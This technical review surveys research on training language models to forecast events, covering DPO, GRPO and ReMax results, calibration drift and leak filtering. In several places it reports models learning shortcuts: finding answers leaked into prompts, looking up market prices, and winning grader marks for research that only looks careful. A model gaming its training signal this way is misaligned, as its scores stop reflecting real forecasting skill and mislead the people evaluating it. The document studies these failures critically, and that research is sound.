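Preference training uses both the better and the worse of a model's answers. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) took 9,800 Polymarket questions that had resolved between July and mid-December 2024. Two small models, Phi-4 and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, each read a summary of the news and forecast every question twice. If the two forecasts were 4% and 8% and the question resolved No, the answer giving 4% was the better one. After the researchers dropped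 questions on which a model kept giving the same number, 9,427 pairs remained. They then applied Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes a model more likely to write the better answer in each pair and less likely to write the worse one.

They also trained control models on the same pairs with the rankings randomized. The control models read the same news, so comparing against them helps show how much of any improvement comes from learning from outcomes and how much comes from reading about recent events. The test used 2,300 questions that resolved at least ten days after the last training question.

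| Version | Phi-4 | DeepSeek-R1 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.221 | 0.212 |
| Control with random rankings | 0.214 | 0.212 |
| Trained on real outcomes | 0.200 | 0.197 |

Both trained models did significantly better than their controls and about as well as GPT-4o (0.196), a much larger model. The comparison with the controls doesn't establish what they learned, because real rankings also reflect how often Polymarket questions resolve No. A model can improve its score by learning that frequency without reasoning any better about individual events.

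Ranking also ignores how much better one forecast scores than another. If an event has a 20% chance of happening, a forecast of 10% will score better than one of 20% four times out of five, and DPO uses only which one scored better. The trained models did make more confident forecasts. DeepSeek's forecasts had a Brier score below 0.05 on 33% of questions, up from 23%, but they also scored above 0.5 slightly more often (8.5%, up from 7.5%). The extra confidence helped overall here, probably because the untrained models had been hedging.

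### Rewarding the probability itself

Outcome-based reinforcement learning uses the score, so a badly wrong forecast changes the model more than a slightly wrong one. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, applied it to the same 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They collected 10,000 Polymarket questions, chose a random forecast date for each, and supplied headlines from before that date. They trained the model on the questions in chronological order, using each only once because repeated passes led it to memorize outcomes. All 1,265 test questions had forecast dates after the last training question had resolved.

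Standard GRPO produced too many extreme forecasts. It put 39% of them below 10% or above 90%, many at exactly 0 or 1. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference with Emmanuel Macron, the model reasoned that this was extremely unlikely and answered 0.000. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation cut the share of extreme forecasts to 8%, but the model began to mix Chinese into its English and write broken sentences. Adding penalties for gibberish, foreign text and missing explanations reduced both problems.

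The most accurate method was ReMax, a relative of GRPO that compares each reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward and does not divide by the standard deviation. Training with it on 10,000 questions lowered the Brier score from 0.215 to 0.199. This improvement of 0.016 is close to the 0.015 that DPO had achieved on the same model with a similar number of questions, although the two tests used different questions.

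Turtel and colleagues then added 100,000 questions that a language model had written from news and other data.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Average calibration gap |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| GRPO without the division, 110,000 questions | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, 110,000 questions, seven forecasts averaged | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

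The best version beat o1 by a statistically significant 0.011, but it averaged seven forecasts, and there is no sign that o1 did. A single forecast from the earlier ReMax model scored 0.199, barely better than o1. Averaging may also explain some of the improvement from 0.199 to 0.190, so that improvement can't be credited to the extra questions alone. The market still scored far better than every model.

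In a simulation, Turtel and colleagues had the models bet one share on every test question at the market price plus one cent. The ReMax model made $52 on stakes of $433, and o1 made $39. Almost all of the ReMax model's profit came from questions the market priced between 40% and 60%. The result suggests that the trained model's forecasts contained some information that was not in the price, though real bets could have moved prices in these markets.

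### Why dividing by the standard deviation teaches the wrong number

In the earlier group of forecasts of 10%, 20% and 30%, if the event's true probability is 20%, training should encourage the 20% forecast most on average.

| Forecast | Advantage if No | Advantage if Yes | Average, undivided | Average after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.037 | −0.163 | −0.003 | +0.64 |
| 20% | +0.007 | +0.007 | +0.007 | +0.17 |
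| 30% | −0.043 | +0.157 | −0.003 | −0.81 |

The second and third columns subtract the group's mean reward but do not divide by the standard deviation. The averages weight No at 80% and Yes at 20%. Training favours the honest forecast without the division, but favours 10% with it. In this group the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.131 if the event happens and only 0.033 if it does not, so dividing shrinks the rare but heavy penalty for being wrong to about the size of the common, small reward for being right.

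Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, work out which probability the division ends up teaching. Let $q$ be the true probability given the evidence, and let $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ be the standard deviations of the rewards when the event happens and when it does not. For large groups of answers based on the same evidence, their Proposition 2 implies that standard GRPO pushes a yes/no forecast towards

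$$\tilde{q} = \frac{q/(\sigma_1 + \epsilon)}{q/(\sigma_1 + \epsilon) + (1-q)/(\sigma_0 + \epsilon)}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The target equals $q$ only if $\sigma_1 = \sigma_0$.

To see how far it moves, suppose the forecasts cluster around $p$ with a small standard deviation $s$. If the event happens, the reward is $-(1-p)^2$, which changes by $2(1-p)$ for each unit of $p$, so $\sigma_1 \approx 2(1-p)s$. If it does not happen, the reward is $-p^2$, and $\sigma_0 \approx 2ps$. Ignoring $\epsilon$ and writing the target as odds gives

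$$\frac{\tilde{q}}{1-\tilde{q}} = \frac{q}{1-q} \cdot \frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_1} \approx \frac{q}{1-q} \cdot \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the true probability is 0.2 and the forecasts are already close to it, both fractions are about 1/4. The target odds are then about 1/16, which is a probability of 1/17, or about 0.06. Training toward this target therefore moves an accurate model away from the true probability, much like applying Platt scaling with $a$ = 2 to a forecaster that needed no correction.

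The target also moves as the forecasts approach it. Once they reach 0.06, the same formula gives odds of 1/4 × 1/16 = 1/64, or about 1.5%. Forecasts keep drifting towards 0% for events less likely than not, and towards 100% for events more likely than not. Replacing the Brier reward with a logarithmic one doesn't help, since the ratio of the two standard deviations is the same to a first approximation. With more than two possible outcomes, the distortion can take other forms, including flatter forecasts.

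Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, had already seen this drift in a simple experiment. They invented 20 categories of yes/no question, each with its own hidden probability of Yes, and trained a minimal model to state a percentage from 1 to 99. After training with standard GRPO, the model gave 1% for every category whose probability was below 50% and 99% for every category above it. The average calibration gap was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. Both versions put 75% of their forecasts on the correct side of 50%, so a team that monitored only accuracy during training would miss the problem.

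Ye and colleagues found that the division did the same damage to a large model forecasting real events. On a version of the Brier score that sums over all possible answers, GLM-4.5-Air scored 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it. About half of that difference seems to come from unusable answers, of which the model gave 121 with the division and 3 without it. When the reward was logarithmic, the scores were 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it. That comparison is cleaner because both versions gave about a dozen unusable answers.

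The remedy is to subtract the group's average but skip the division. This keeps the expected update in the right direction, and most of the recent forecasting work does it.

### Writing training questions from the news

Prediction markets supply a limited number of questions. Most are yes/no, so a model with poor reasoning will often be right by luck. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, by Chandak, Goel and colleagues, trains models on questions that call for a short written answer, where a lucky guess is much less likely. One example is who parliament would confirm as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025 (Yulia Svyrydenko).

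The team began with about 248,000 articles from outlets such as Forbes, CNN and the Hindustan Times, published between June 2023 and April 2025. A language model wrote up to three questions from each article, about 745,000 in all. A second model rejected 60% of them, mostly because the article did not clearly settle the answer, and then kept the best question from each article. More than 40% of these still contained the answer in the question, background or resolution criteria. The second model rewrote those passages, and a simple text search caught the rest. After removing numerical answers and questions that resolved before 2024, the team had 52,183 questions. The training set cost about $2,200 to make.

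Filtering the training questions mattered more than the number of questions. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the prompt. When leaked answers were removed, training improved its forecasts, and 10,000 fully filtered questions produced a better model than 30,000 with only the leaks removed.

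For each question, the model gives one answer and its probability $c$ that the answer is right. Chandak and colleagues compared three rewards:

| Reward | If the answer is right | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 |
| Brier | 1 − (1 − *c*)² | −*c*² |
| Accuracy + Brier | 2 − (1 − *c*)² | −*c*² |

The accuracy reward doesn't depend on the stated confidence $c$, so it gave the model no incentive to report $c$ honestly, and the model would have scored better by always reporting zero. The Brier reward is proper but gives little incentive to attempt a hard question. If the model's best guess has a 5% chance of being right, giving that guess with 5% confidence yields an average reward of 0.05² = 0.0025, while answering "Unknown" with zero confidence yields 0. The model trained on the Brier reward gave such non-answers about 40% of the time. Adding the accuracy term raises the average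 reward for the same guess to 0.0525. The best value of $c$ stays the same because the bonus for a right answer doesn't depend on it. Non-answers fell to about 4%, accuracy rose, and the Brier score was as good as before.

The prompts also contained news. To guard against leaks, the team used an archive of a million articles and supplied only passages published at least a month before the question resolved. The benefit of retrieval levelled off after five passages. During training, each prompt contained a random number of passages, from zero to five, so that the model would learn to forecast with little or no evidence.

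The final model, OpenForecaster-8B, also trained on 2,000 yes/no questions from Metaculus. On 302 written-answer questions from May to August 2025, it had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model about 15 times its size, though several larger models got more answers right. On 86 questions from FutureX, it was the most accurate model tested. But on 449 yes/no questions from Metaculus, gpt-oss-120b did significantly better. OpenForecaster-8B's long-range forecasts also became more consistent with one another. The paper's main text reports improvements of 44% and 19% on two measures, but the detailed results show only 15% and 4%, and consistency between a question and its negation got worse.

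In a smaller comparison with 20,000 training questions, training only on written-answer questions did not improve forecasts on yes/no questions, and training only on yes/no questions barely helped with written answers. Ye and colleagues later trained GLM-4.5-Air the same way and tested it as an agent that searches for its own evidence. Its Brier score improved on FutureX, from 0.612 to 0.583, but worsened on Forecast-Dojo, from 0.731 to 0.765. The trained model made fewer searches and read less than the original. It also gave a probability only for the answer it rated most likely, so Ye and colleagues had to divide the remaining probability equally among the other options, which probably hurt its score.

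Chandak and colleagues also tried imitation. They paid $15 for Grok-3-Mini's worked forecasts on 10,000 questions and trained Qwen3 to copy them before starting reinforcement learning. The combination was more accurate and better calibrated than reinforcement learning alone, but its Brier score was slightly worse. The imitation step took about 40 hours of processor time, compared with roughly 1,000 for the reinforcement learning.

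### Training a model inside a forecasting system

Most of these experiments used small models and simple prompts. In *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines, Jeen and Aitchison of the forecasting company Mantic describe training a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as part of a system that had already done well in tournaments.

Mantic's research agents first investigated about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this event occur before this date?", and the team stored their findings. The model being trained reads the findings but does not give a probability directly. Instead it describes several scenarios, gives each a weight, and specifies when the event would probably happen in each one. For a question on whether a minister will resign by 1 July, it might give a 20% weight to a scandal that forces a quick exit and 80% to business as usual. If the chance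 of a resignation by the deadline is 75% in the first scenario and 5% in the second, the forecast is 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 19%. (These numbers are invented.)

The team sampled eight forecasts per question and used GRPO without the division. Training was less stable with the logarithmic score, perhaps because it has no lower limit, so they used the Brier score as the reward. On yes/no questions from Metaculus's second-quarter 2025 tournament, the model's baseline score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro and the other leading models tested. Always answering 18.8%, the share of similar questions that resolved Yes in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3.

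Jeen and Aitchison also trained the model without the stored research and the scenario tools. It gained only 3 points, compared with 7 when trained with them, and never reached the 38.6 that the untrained model had scored with them. In this experiment, the scaffold alone helped more than training alone. Halawi and colleagues' results had left open whether the gains from scaffolding and training would overlap. Here they reinforced each other, possibly because a model can learn little about weighing evidence when it has none.

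The training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, so many came from after the test period, which weakens this result. A question from autumn 2025, together with the research stored for it, could reveal how an event in the spring had turned out. The post describes no filter against this. Untrained models could not have learned outcomes this way, and a model trained without the research had less chance to, so leakage could have inflated both the 7 points and the difference between 7 and 3. The team also tracked the test score throughout training and reported no confidence intervals.

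The fine-tuned model also made up 40% of the best combination of five forecasts, with 20% each for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Jeen and Aitchison calculated these weights on the test questions and describe no separate set for choosing them, so other weights may work better on new questions. The fine-tuned model still probably makes somewhat different mistakes from the others, since it also received about half the weight in both of the three-model combinations they examined.

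### Market prices as training labels

A single outcome is a noisy training signal. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening and a model's forecasts vary between 30% and 40%. The 30% forecast has a better expected Brier score by only 0.01, while the difference on a single outcome has a standard deviation of 0.09. By the sample-size formula, it would take about 660 such events to tell the two forecasts apart reliably. Sampling more answers per question doesn't help, because they are all scored against the same outcome. Training works only because errors such as overrating dramatic news recur across many questions, whose combined outcomes provide enough evidence to correct them.

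*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025), a University of Oxford thesis, tests a way to avoid the noise. Levy first trained three versions of a small model on school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. The first version was trained on the true answers. The second was trained on weighted coin flips that used the answer as a percentage chance, so a problem with the answer 30 had a 30% chance of being labelled 100 and was otherwise labelled 0. The third was trained only on the required format. After 512 examples, the first version was right about 75% of the time, the second 65% and the third 67.5%. Training on coin flips usually gave worse results than training on the format alone.

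Levy therefore rewarded models for how closely their forecasts matched the current market price instead of the outcome. The training data were the 512 most-traded Polymarket questions, each with a short news summary. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved from −1.66 to −0.42 on a logarithmic measure in which higher is better, compared with −0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

This shows that a small model can learn to predict a price, which is an easier target than the outcome. Training on the price also limits what the model can learn, because it isn't rewarded for forecasts that are more accurate than the market's. Models with 3 and 7 billion parameters performed about as well as the smallest, and Levy concludes that the short summaries limited all of them. One summary wrongly implied that a market on the Israel–Iran ceasefire had resolved Yes, and a trained model answered 100%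 when the price was close to zero. With longer summaries, Claude improved much more than the small models did.

Levy also trained models on real outcomes, using questions from Manifold and Metaculus and a tool for reading old versions of Wikipedia articles. The models ended up answering 50% to every question. Levy blamed noise in the outcomes, but later conceded, in a note added in October 2026, that the experiments had kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which weakened the results on outcomes. The division may explain the arithmetic experiment, since it sets a first target of about 16 when the true answer is 30. It explains the failed forecasting run less well, because it should push forecasts to the extremes rather than to 50%. Small models that made poor use of the Wikipedia tool may have lacked the information to tell the questions apart. Turtel and colleagues got clear gains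 from raw outcomes with 10,000 questions, so the noise doesn't rule out training on outcomes.

### How many questions does training need?

Training may not need many questions to produce a useful gain. The Thinking Machines recipe trains on 1,024 questions from markets that closed before 20 October 2025 and validates on 256 questions from events first observed on or after that date.

| Model and method | Training questions | Brier score before | After |
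|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, DPO | 9,427 | 0.212 | 0.197 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, ReMax | 10,000 | 0.215 | 0.199 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, GRPO | 1,024 | 0.200 | 0.171 |
| GLM-5.3, GRPO | 1,024 | 0.205 | 0.153 |

The test questions differ between rows, so only the change within each row is informative. More than half of the improvement in the last two rows came from the first 256 questions. Part of GLM-5.3's early gain came from better formatting, because at the start 1.4% of its answers were unreadable and earned no reward. Some of the rest may have come from learning the base rate. On the validation questions, always forecasting the training set's frequency of Yes would score 0.229, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50%.

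These two gains are less certain than they look. Scores varied by up to 0.036 between checkpoints, and many validation questions are about the same event, such as the three on whether Paris, Madrid or neither would win. According to the recipe, Qwen's publisher has not confirmed the model's early-2025 cutoff, and the recipe gives no cutoff for GLM-5.3. If either model had seen news from late 2025, training could have rewarded it for remembering outcomes.

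Training on more questions keeps helping, at least for a model that starts out weak. Chandak and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on larger and larger parts of their dataset. Its accuracy rose by about 25 percentage points in total, and both accuracy and Brier score were still improving at the full size. The model had no earlier reinforcement learning, so some of the gain may come from learning to reason through a question at all, and a stronger model might level off much sooner.

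Training would produce a quick early gain if it mainly corrected a model's general habits, such as hedging, which Platt scaling can also correct. These studies mainly compare the trained model with the raw model, not a recalibrated one. A rough calculation suggests that recalibration alone would not have matched the improvement in Turtel and colleagues' model. If the model's average calibration gap of 0.089 was spread evenly, removing it would improve the Brier score by about 0.008, a third of the 0.025 that training and averaging achieved together. OpenForecaster's written answers also became more accurate, which adjusting its stated confidence could not have achieved.

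## Can a model be trained to do its own research?

Ye and colleagues used OpenForecaster's method to train a model on supplied articles. When the model later had to search for itself, it made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, down from 12.4 before training. In 2026, several teams instead had their models search during training.

### How the final score shapes the search

Suppose a training question is whether two companies will complete a merger by 1 June. The model starts with only the question and a forecast date. In one attempt it searches for news of the merger, opens two articles and answers 70%. In another it looks up the regulator's calendar, finds that no ruling is due until July, and answers 5%. If the merger isn't complete by 1 June, the second attempt scores better. GRPO then makes everything the model wrote in that attempt more likely, including its query about the calendar, its choice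 of what to read and its decision to stop. GRPO doesn't train the model to produce the text the tools returned, because the model didn't write it.

This is a crude way to teach research because one score covers the whole attempt, so a useless query in a successful attempt is reinforced as much as the decisive one. The model can learn which habits help only if they recur across many attempts, so training takes a lot of computation. Ye and colleagues sampled 16 attempts for every question and date, and a full run took about 62 hours on 136 H200 processors.

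Leaks also do more harm in training than in a backtest, because a model that finds the answer on a badly dated page earns a high reward and learns to look for similar pages. Every tool therefore has to hide information from after the forecast date. Ye and colleagues use the news archive from *Forecast-Dojo*, which stores each article as it stood when a crawler saved it, without later edits. The reading tool opens only articles returned by a search with the same forecast date, and it checks their dates again. The model can run code, but only on a machine without internet access.

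Afifi and colleagues let their agent search the live web, but they filter the results. A blocklist excludes prediction markets, a program removes results and lines of text dated after the cutoff, and a small Claude model judges whether each remaining result reveals the outcome.

Strict filters can leave an agent with very little to read. One question, with a cutoff of 11 June 2026, was whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The trained agent's first two searches returned old material, and the filters blocked the first two pages it tried to open. Its forecast had fallen to 8% when its last search returned an April 2026 article about current nuclear talks. The agent raised its forecast to 75%. It then read a summary of the article, noticed that the talks ran through mediators while the question required Trump to be physically present, and submitted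 20%. The answer was No. Claude Opus 4.5 submitted 35% on the same question, after two of its three searches returned nothing.

### Evidence not found and evidence misjudged

An agent can fall short of the best possible forecast in two ways. It may miss evidence that was available, which Ye and colleagues call the information gap, or turn the evidence it found into the wrong probability, which they call the reporting gap. For a yes/no question, let $q$ be the best forecast from everything in the archive on that date, $h$ the best forecast from what the agent found, and $p$ the forecast it reported. If $Y$ is the outcome, then with the Brier score

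$$E[(p-Y)^2] - E[(q-Y)^2] = \underbrace{E[(q-h)^2]}_{\text{information gap}} + \underbrace{E[(h-p)^2]}_{\text{reporting gap}}$$

When a question has more than two possible answers, each term sums the squared differences over all of them. The formula assumes that no information from after the forecast date has leaked.

In the merger example, suppose the agent finds only an article confirming that both companies still want the deal. In half of these cases, the archive also contains a report that the regulator is about to approve it, which makes the true chance 80%. In the other half, it contains a report that the regulator will object, which makes the true chance 20%. An agent that has seen neither report should forecast 50%, but this one forecasts 70%. The information gap is 0.3² = 0.09 and the reporting gap is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.13.

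The total is right on average but not in each case. When the regulator is about to approve, a forecast of 70% is close to the best one, and the penalty is only 0.01. When the regulator is about to object, the penalty for the same forecast is 0.25. The average penalty is 0.13.

Recalibrating this agent or training it on supplied articles could remove at most the 0.04, while only better searching could remove the 0.09. But nobody can observe $q$ or $h$ for real events, so measuring the two gaps requires an experiment.

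### Results on GLM-4.5-Air

Ye and colleagues used a method they call AlphaBet to train GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model released in July 2025. The training set was 1,028 Polymarket events with forecast dates from August 2025 to February 2026, so the model couldn't have memorized the outcomes. It forecast most events as of several dates, for a total of 3,965 event-date pairs, and each forecast earned a reward based on its Brier score. All the test events came after the training events, and the Brier scores again add up the squared errors for every answer.

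| Version | Forecast-Dojo | FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.771 | 0.680 |
| Untrained GLM-4.5-Air | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| Untrained, in Murphy's scaffold | 0.671 | 0.592 |
| AlphaBet, one date per event | 0.668 | 0.540 |
| AlphaBet, several dates, with a notebook | 0.630 | 0.545 |
| AlphaBet, several dates | 0.626 | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.624 | 0.497 |

The market price scored 0.498 on the Forecast-Dojo events, and training closed about 45% of the gap between the untrained model's score and the market's. Training also raised accuracy from 41.6% to 50.5% on those events and from 51.3% to 57.9% on FutureX.

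Murphy's scaffold, in which the model keeps a running summary of its beliefs, achieved more than half of the same gain on Forecast-Dojo without any training, but much less on FutureX. The comparison slightly favours the scaffold, because Ye and colleagues averaged its forecasts from four runs before scoring them but scored each run of the other versions separately. They do not report testing the trained model inside the scaffold, so it is unclear whether the two gains would add up.

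Training on several dates per event worked better than training on one, especially for early forecasts. The advantage was 0.072 for forecasts made more than 14 days before the event closed and 0.017 for those made in the last three days. The model may have learned how much to trust incomplete evidence. But the single-date version also had only about a quarter as many distinct training examples, which could explain the difference too. To isolate the benefit of revisiting events, researchers would need to compare training on 3,965 event-date combinations from 1,028 events with training on 3,965 separate events.

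Letting the model carry a notebook from one date to the next did not help, probably because the reward for each date covered only that day's forecast, so the model got no credit for notes that became useful later.

### Did the model learn to search or to judge?

To separate the two gaps, Ye and colleagues saved the search results and articles that the untrained and trained agents had found, then gave both collections to four models without tools. Any difference between models given the same collection comes from judgment, and any difference between one model's results on the two collections comes from the search.

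| Reader | Untrained agent's articles | Trained agent's articles | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained GLM-4.5-Air | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| Trained GLM-4.5-Air | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |

All four readers did significantly better with the trained agent's articles, by 0.011 to 0.016. Claude and GPT-5.6 Terra had no part in the training, so the articles were more useful in general, not just to the trained agent.

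Changing the reader made a bigger difference. With the same articles, the trained GLM-4.5-Air beat the untrained one by about 0.06, so roughly four fifths of the total improvement, from 0.702 to 0.628, came from judgment. More than half of that advantage (0.035) remained when neither reader had articles. Without them, the untrained model scored 0.801, worse than giving every answer the same probability, which is a sign of overconfidence. Much of what the model learned in training was therefore probably a better default level of confidence, and a scaffold might achieve some of that with recalibration.

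The untrained model could already search fairly well. The articles it found improved its score by 0.099, from 0.801 to 0.702, and training the search improved the score by only another 0.016. The experiment is incomplete because the readers couldn't see the agents' calculations. It also shows a smaller improvement than the full test, 0.074 rather than 0.105. Part of the difference may come from scoring, since unusable answers received the worst possible score in the full test but were treated as equal probabilities in this one.

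### A small agent against much larger models

In October 2026, Afifi and colleagues reported that a small trained agent had outperformed Claude Opus 4.5. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which activates only 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time, for one pass over 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions. The agent could take ten steps and make three web searches, but could not see the market price. The reward was one minus the Brier score. Failing to answer earned 0.55, less than the 0.75 that a 50% forecast always earns, so the agent had no incentive to skip questions.

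Training changed the agent's behaviour. It completed almost 100% of its forecasts, up from 79%, and its calibration error fell by 31%, from 0.185 to 0.128. Search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per forecast, which Afifi and colleagues interpret as discipline about evidence. But the untrained agent was attempting more than the three searches it was allowed, so some of the drop may only mean that the model learned the limit. In a separate run with search switched off, calibration error fell by even more, from 0.170 to 0.103, so the model could evidently become better calibrated without getting better at research.

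On 265 test questions, the trained agent scored 0.254 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256, both slightly worse than always answering 50%, which scores 0.25. The market price scored 0.189, so the questions were at least partly predictable. A perfectly calibrated forecaster has an expected score no worse than 0.25, however little it knows, so the likely problem is overconfidence. Chance could also explain such small shortfalls.

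The difference of 0.002 between the two models can't be distinguished from chance. By the sample-size formula, detecting it reliably would take about 44,000 questions if the standard deviation of the paired differences is 0.15, and about 4,900 if it is 0.05. The trained agent's leads over Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Gemini models are larger, at 0.019 to 0.032. The smallest difference a test of this size can detect is near the top of that range.

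Moving each of the trained agent's forecasts halfway to 50% might have helped more than beating Opus did. If the forecasts were typically 20 percentage points from 50%, this would have lowered the agent's score from 0.254 to about 0.242.

Afifi and colleagues emphasize that their agent's lead over Opus grew to 0.007 on the 104 questions that the market priced between 30% and 70%. On those questions the agent scored 0.274 and Opus 0.281, both above 0.25, while the market scored 0.232. A model that was only slightly less overconfident than its rivals would show the same pattern. The stronger result is that the small agent performed about as well as Opus for roughly 1 cent per question instead of 24.

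### Training on events that haven't happened yet

*FutureWorld*, from April 2026, needs no date filters because it trains on live questions. Every day at 20:00, the system collects questions from 72 websites and keeps 500, balanced across subjects. The model searches the web and forecasts each question four times. The next evening, a program looks up the answers, calculates the Brier rewards and uses the stored attempts to update the model's weights.

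This limits training to questions that resolve within a day, such as whether the high temperature in Dallas would be between 84 and 85°F. Even then, about 36% of the questions had no available answer when the program checked, and the system discarded them. Some were about postponed events, so the model gets little practice at forecasting delays.

The team trained three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, for eight days. They then tested the original and all eight daily versions of each model on the same 500 new questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved as training went on. The models also did better on multiple-choice and numerical questions, which they had not trained on, and in some cases beat GPT-5.4 with web search.

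These tests do not establish that the models became better researchers. A narrow range such as 84–85°F will usually turn out wrong, so a model can improve its score on such questions by learning to give low probabilities. The system also did not block prediction-market websites, so a model could have learned to look up the market price.

### Imitating and grading research

Waiting for outcomes is slow, and a single outcome is weak evidence of whether the research behind a forecast was sound. One alternative is to train the model to imitate a better researcher. *Forecast-Dojo* reports a trial in which a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained on full records of a 235-billion-parameter version researching and forecasting events. The smaller model's tool calls rose from 1.4 to 3.7 per forecast, and its Brier score improved from 0.924 to 0.749. The gain was large, but the model's final score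 was only slightly better than the 0.771 it would have earned by assigning equal probabilities to all outcomes.

Another approach is to grade the research as it happens. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) built an agent that ends each line of inquiry by writing a note with its current probability, the evidence and what to look for next. The scaffold then deletes the raw search results, and the agent continues from the note.

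A larger model, GLM-5.2, grades each stage on search, use of sources, reasoning, probability and notes, without knowing how the event turned out. Each of these five headings has three criteria, each worth up to 2 points. The reward is the total divided by 30, so a stage that earned 5, 4, 4, 3 and 6 points would get 22/30, or about 0.73. A serious fault, such as an invented fact, makes the reward −1 regardless of the other marks.

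The agent, based on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, first learned to work in stages by imitating examples. Chai and colleagues then trained it on graded research for 680 questions, using either GRPO or PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which estimates the expected reward with a second network instead of comparing a group of answers. They tested the trained agents live on Polymarket and ForecastBench questions from late August and September 2026.

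| Version | Polymarket (126 questions) | ForecastBench (229 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained search agent | 0.221 | 0.198 |
| Untrained, with the staged scaffold | 0.193 | not tested |
| Scaffold and imitation | 0.162 | 0.192 |
| Scaffold, imitation and grades (GRPO) | 0.160 | 0.176 |
| Scaffold, imitation and grades (PPO) | 0.147 | 0.151 |
| Market price | 0.134 | not reported |

On the Polymarket questions, the scaffold improved the score by 0.028, imitation added 0.031 and PPO added 0.015. The total gain of 0.074 is convincing, but 126 questions are too few to be sure of each step. If the standard deviation is 0.15, a test of that size would reliably detect only gaps above about 0.037. The best evidence that grading helps is PPO's gain of 0.041 on ForecastBench. However, GRPO gained much less there with the same grading system, and PPO did not improve on imitation on FutureX's multiple-choice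 questions.

Chai and colleagues also tried giving one grade to the whole research session. With PPO, the agent's Polymarket score worsened to 0.238. With GRPO, it reached 0.162, almost matching the version with stages. These agents used neither the scaffold nor imitation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of grading each stage.

### Good research and the look of it

A grader that isn't given the outcomes may reward research that only looks careful. Chai and colleagues prove that grading each stage can push training in the same direction as rewarding outcomes, with less noise. But the proof assumes that each grade equals how much the stage raised the expected final reward, and a checklist of good habits may not measure that.

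Chai and colleagues reviewed 150 research sessions on 30 live questions. Sessions in which reviewers found errors, such as overstated evidence, led to correct predictions about as often as sessions without errors. Chai and colleagues conclude that outcomes are a poor guide to the quality of reasoning. Another possibility is that the errors the reviewers noticed don't matter much for accuracy, in which case training a model to avoid them would improve the appearance of its research more than its forecasts. Thirty questions are too few to tell which explanation is right.

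The grader is instructed not to reward length, self-praise or the number of searches, which guards against some obvious tricks. The agents' responses still grew 14% longer after training with PPO and 24% longer with GRPO, though the longer reasoning may have been useful. On ForecastBench, the GRPO agent's average confidence rose from 69.8% to 74.9% during its research, while its Brier score worsened from 0.176 to 0.183.

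The PPO agent, however, clearly learned something useful. All 26 of its Polymarket forecasts with at least 90% confidence were correct. With GLM-5.2 as its grader, it learned to forecast better than GLM-5.2 itself, which scored 0.174 as an ordinary search agent.

Some of that improvement may come from looking up market prices, which the grader accepts as evidence. One question was whether a character would say "leprechaun" in an episode of the television series *President Curtis*. The GRPO agent's forecast started at 4% because the word is uncommon, then rose to 95% after its research showed that a central character is half-leprechaun and that the price on Polymarket was high. Chai and colleagues don't separate the effect of such prices from that of other evidence.

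Work on other kinds of AI agents suggests ways to make graders more reliable. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), on code and mathematics, trains a grader on sound and flawed reasoning about the same problem, so that it doesn't give high marks for fluent writing alone. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) leaves the grader's weights unchanged and revises its written criteria until its verdicts agree with known results, then tests the criteria on new cases. Forecasting researchers could revise criteria in the same way using resolved questions, and keep only those on which higher marks go with better Brier scores.

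## Which route does better in live competition?

By late 2026, the best systems in live tournaments forecast short-term public questions about as well as the best humans. Most leading entrants with public designs run general models inside elaborate scaffolds. A few also train their own models, but no live contest has isolated the effect of that training.

### Are the best systems level with the best humans?

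Metaculus gives the cleaner answer, because its professionals and bots forecast the same questions at the same time. For a yes/no question, it takes each team's median forecast and calculates a head-to-head score of 100 × ln(*b*/*h*), where *b* and *h* are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to the actual outcome. A negative score means the humans did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
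|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
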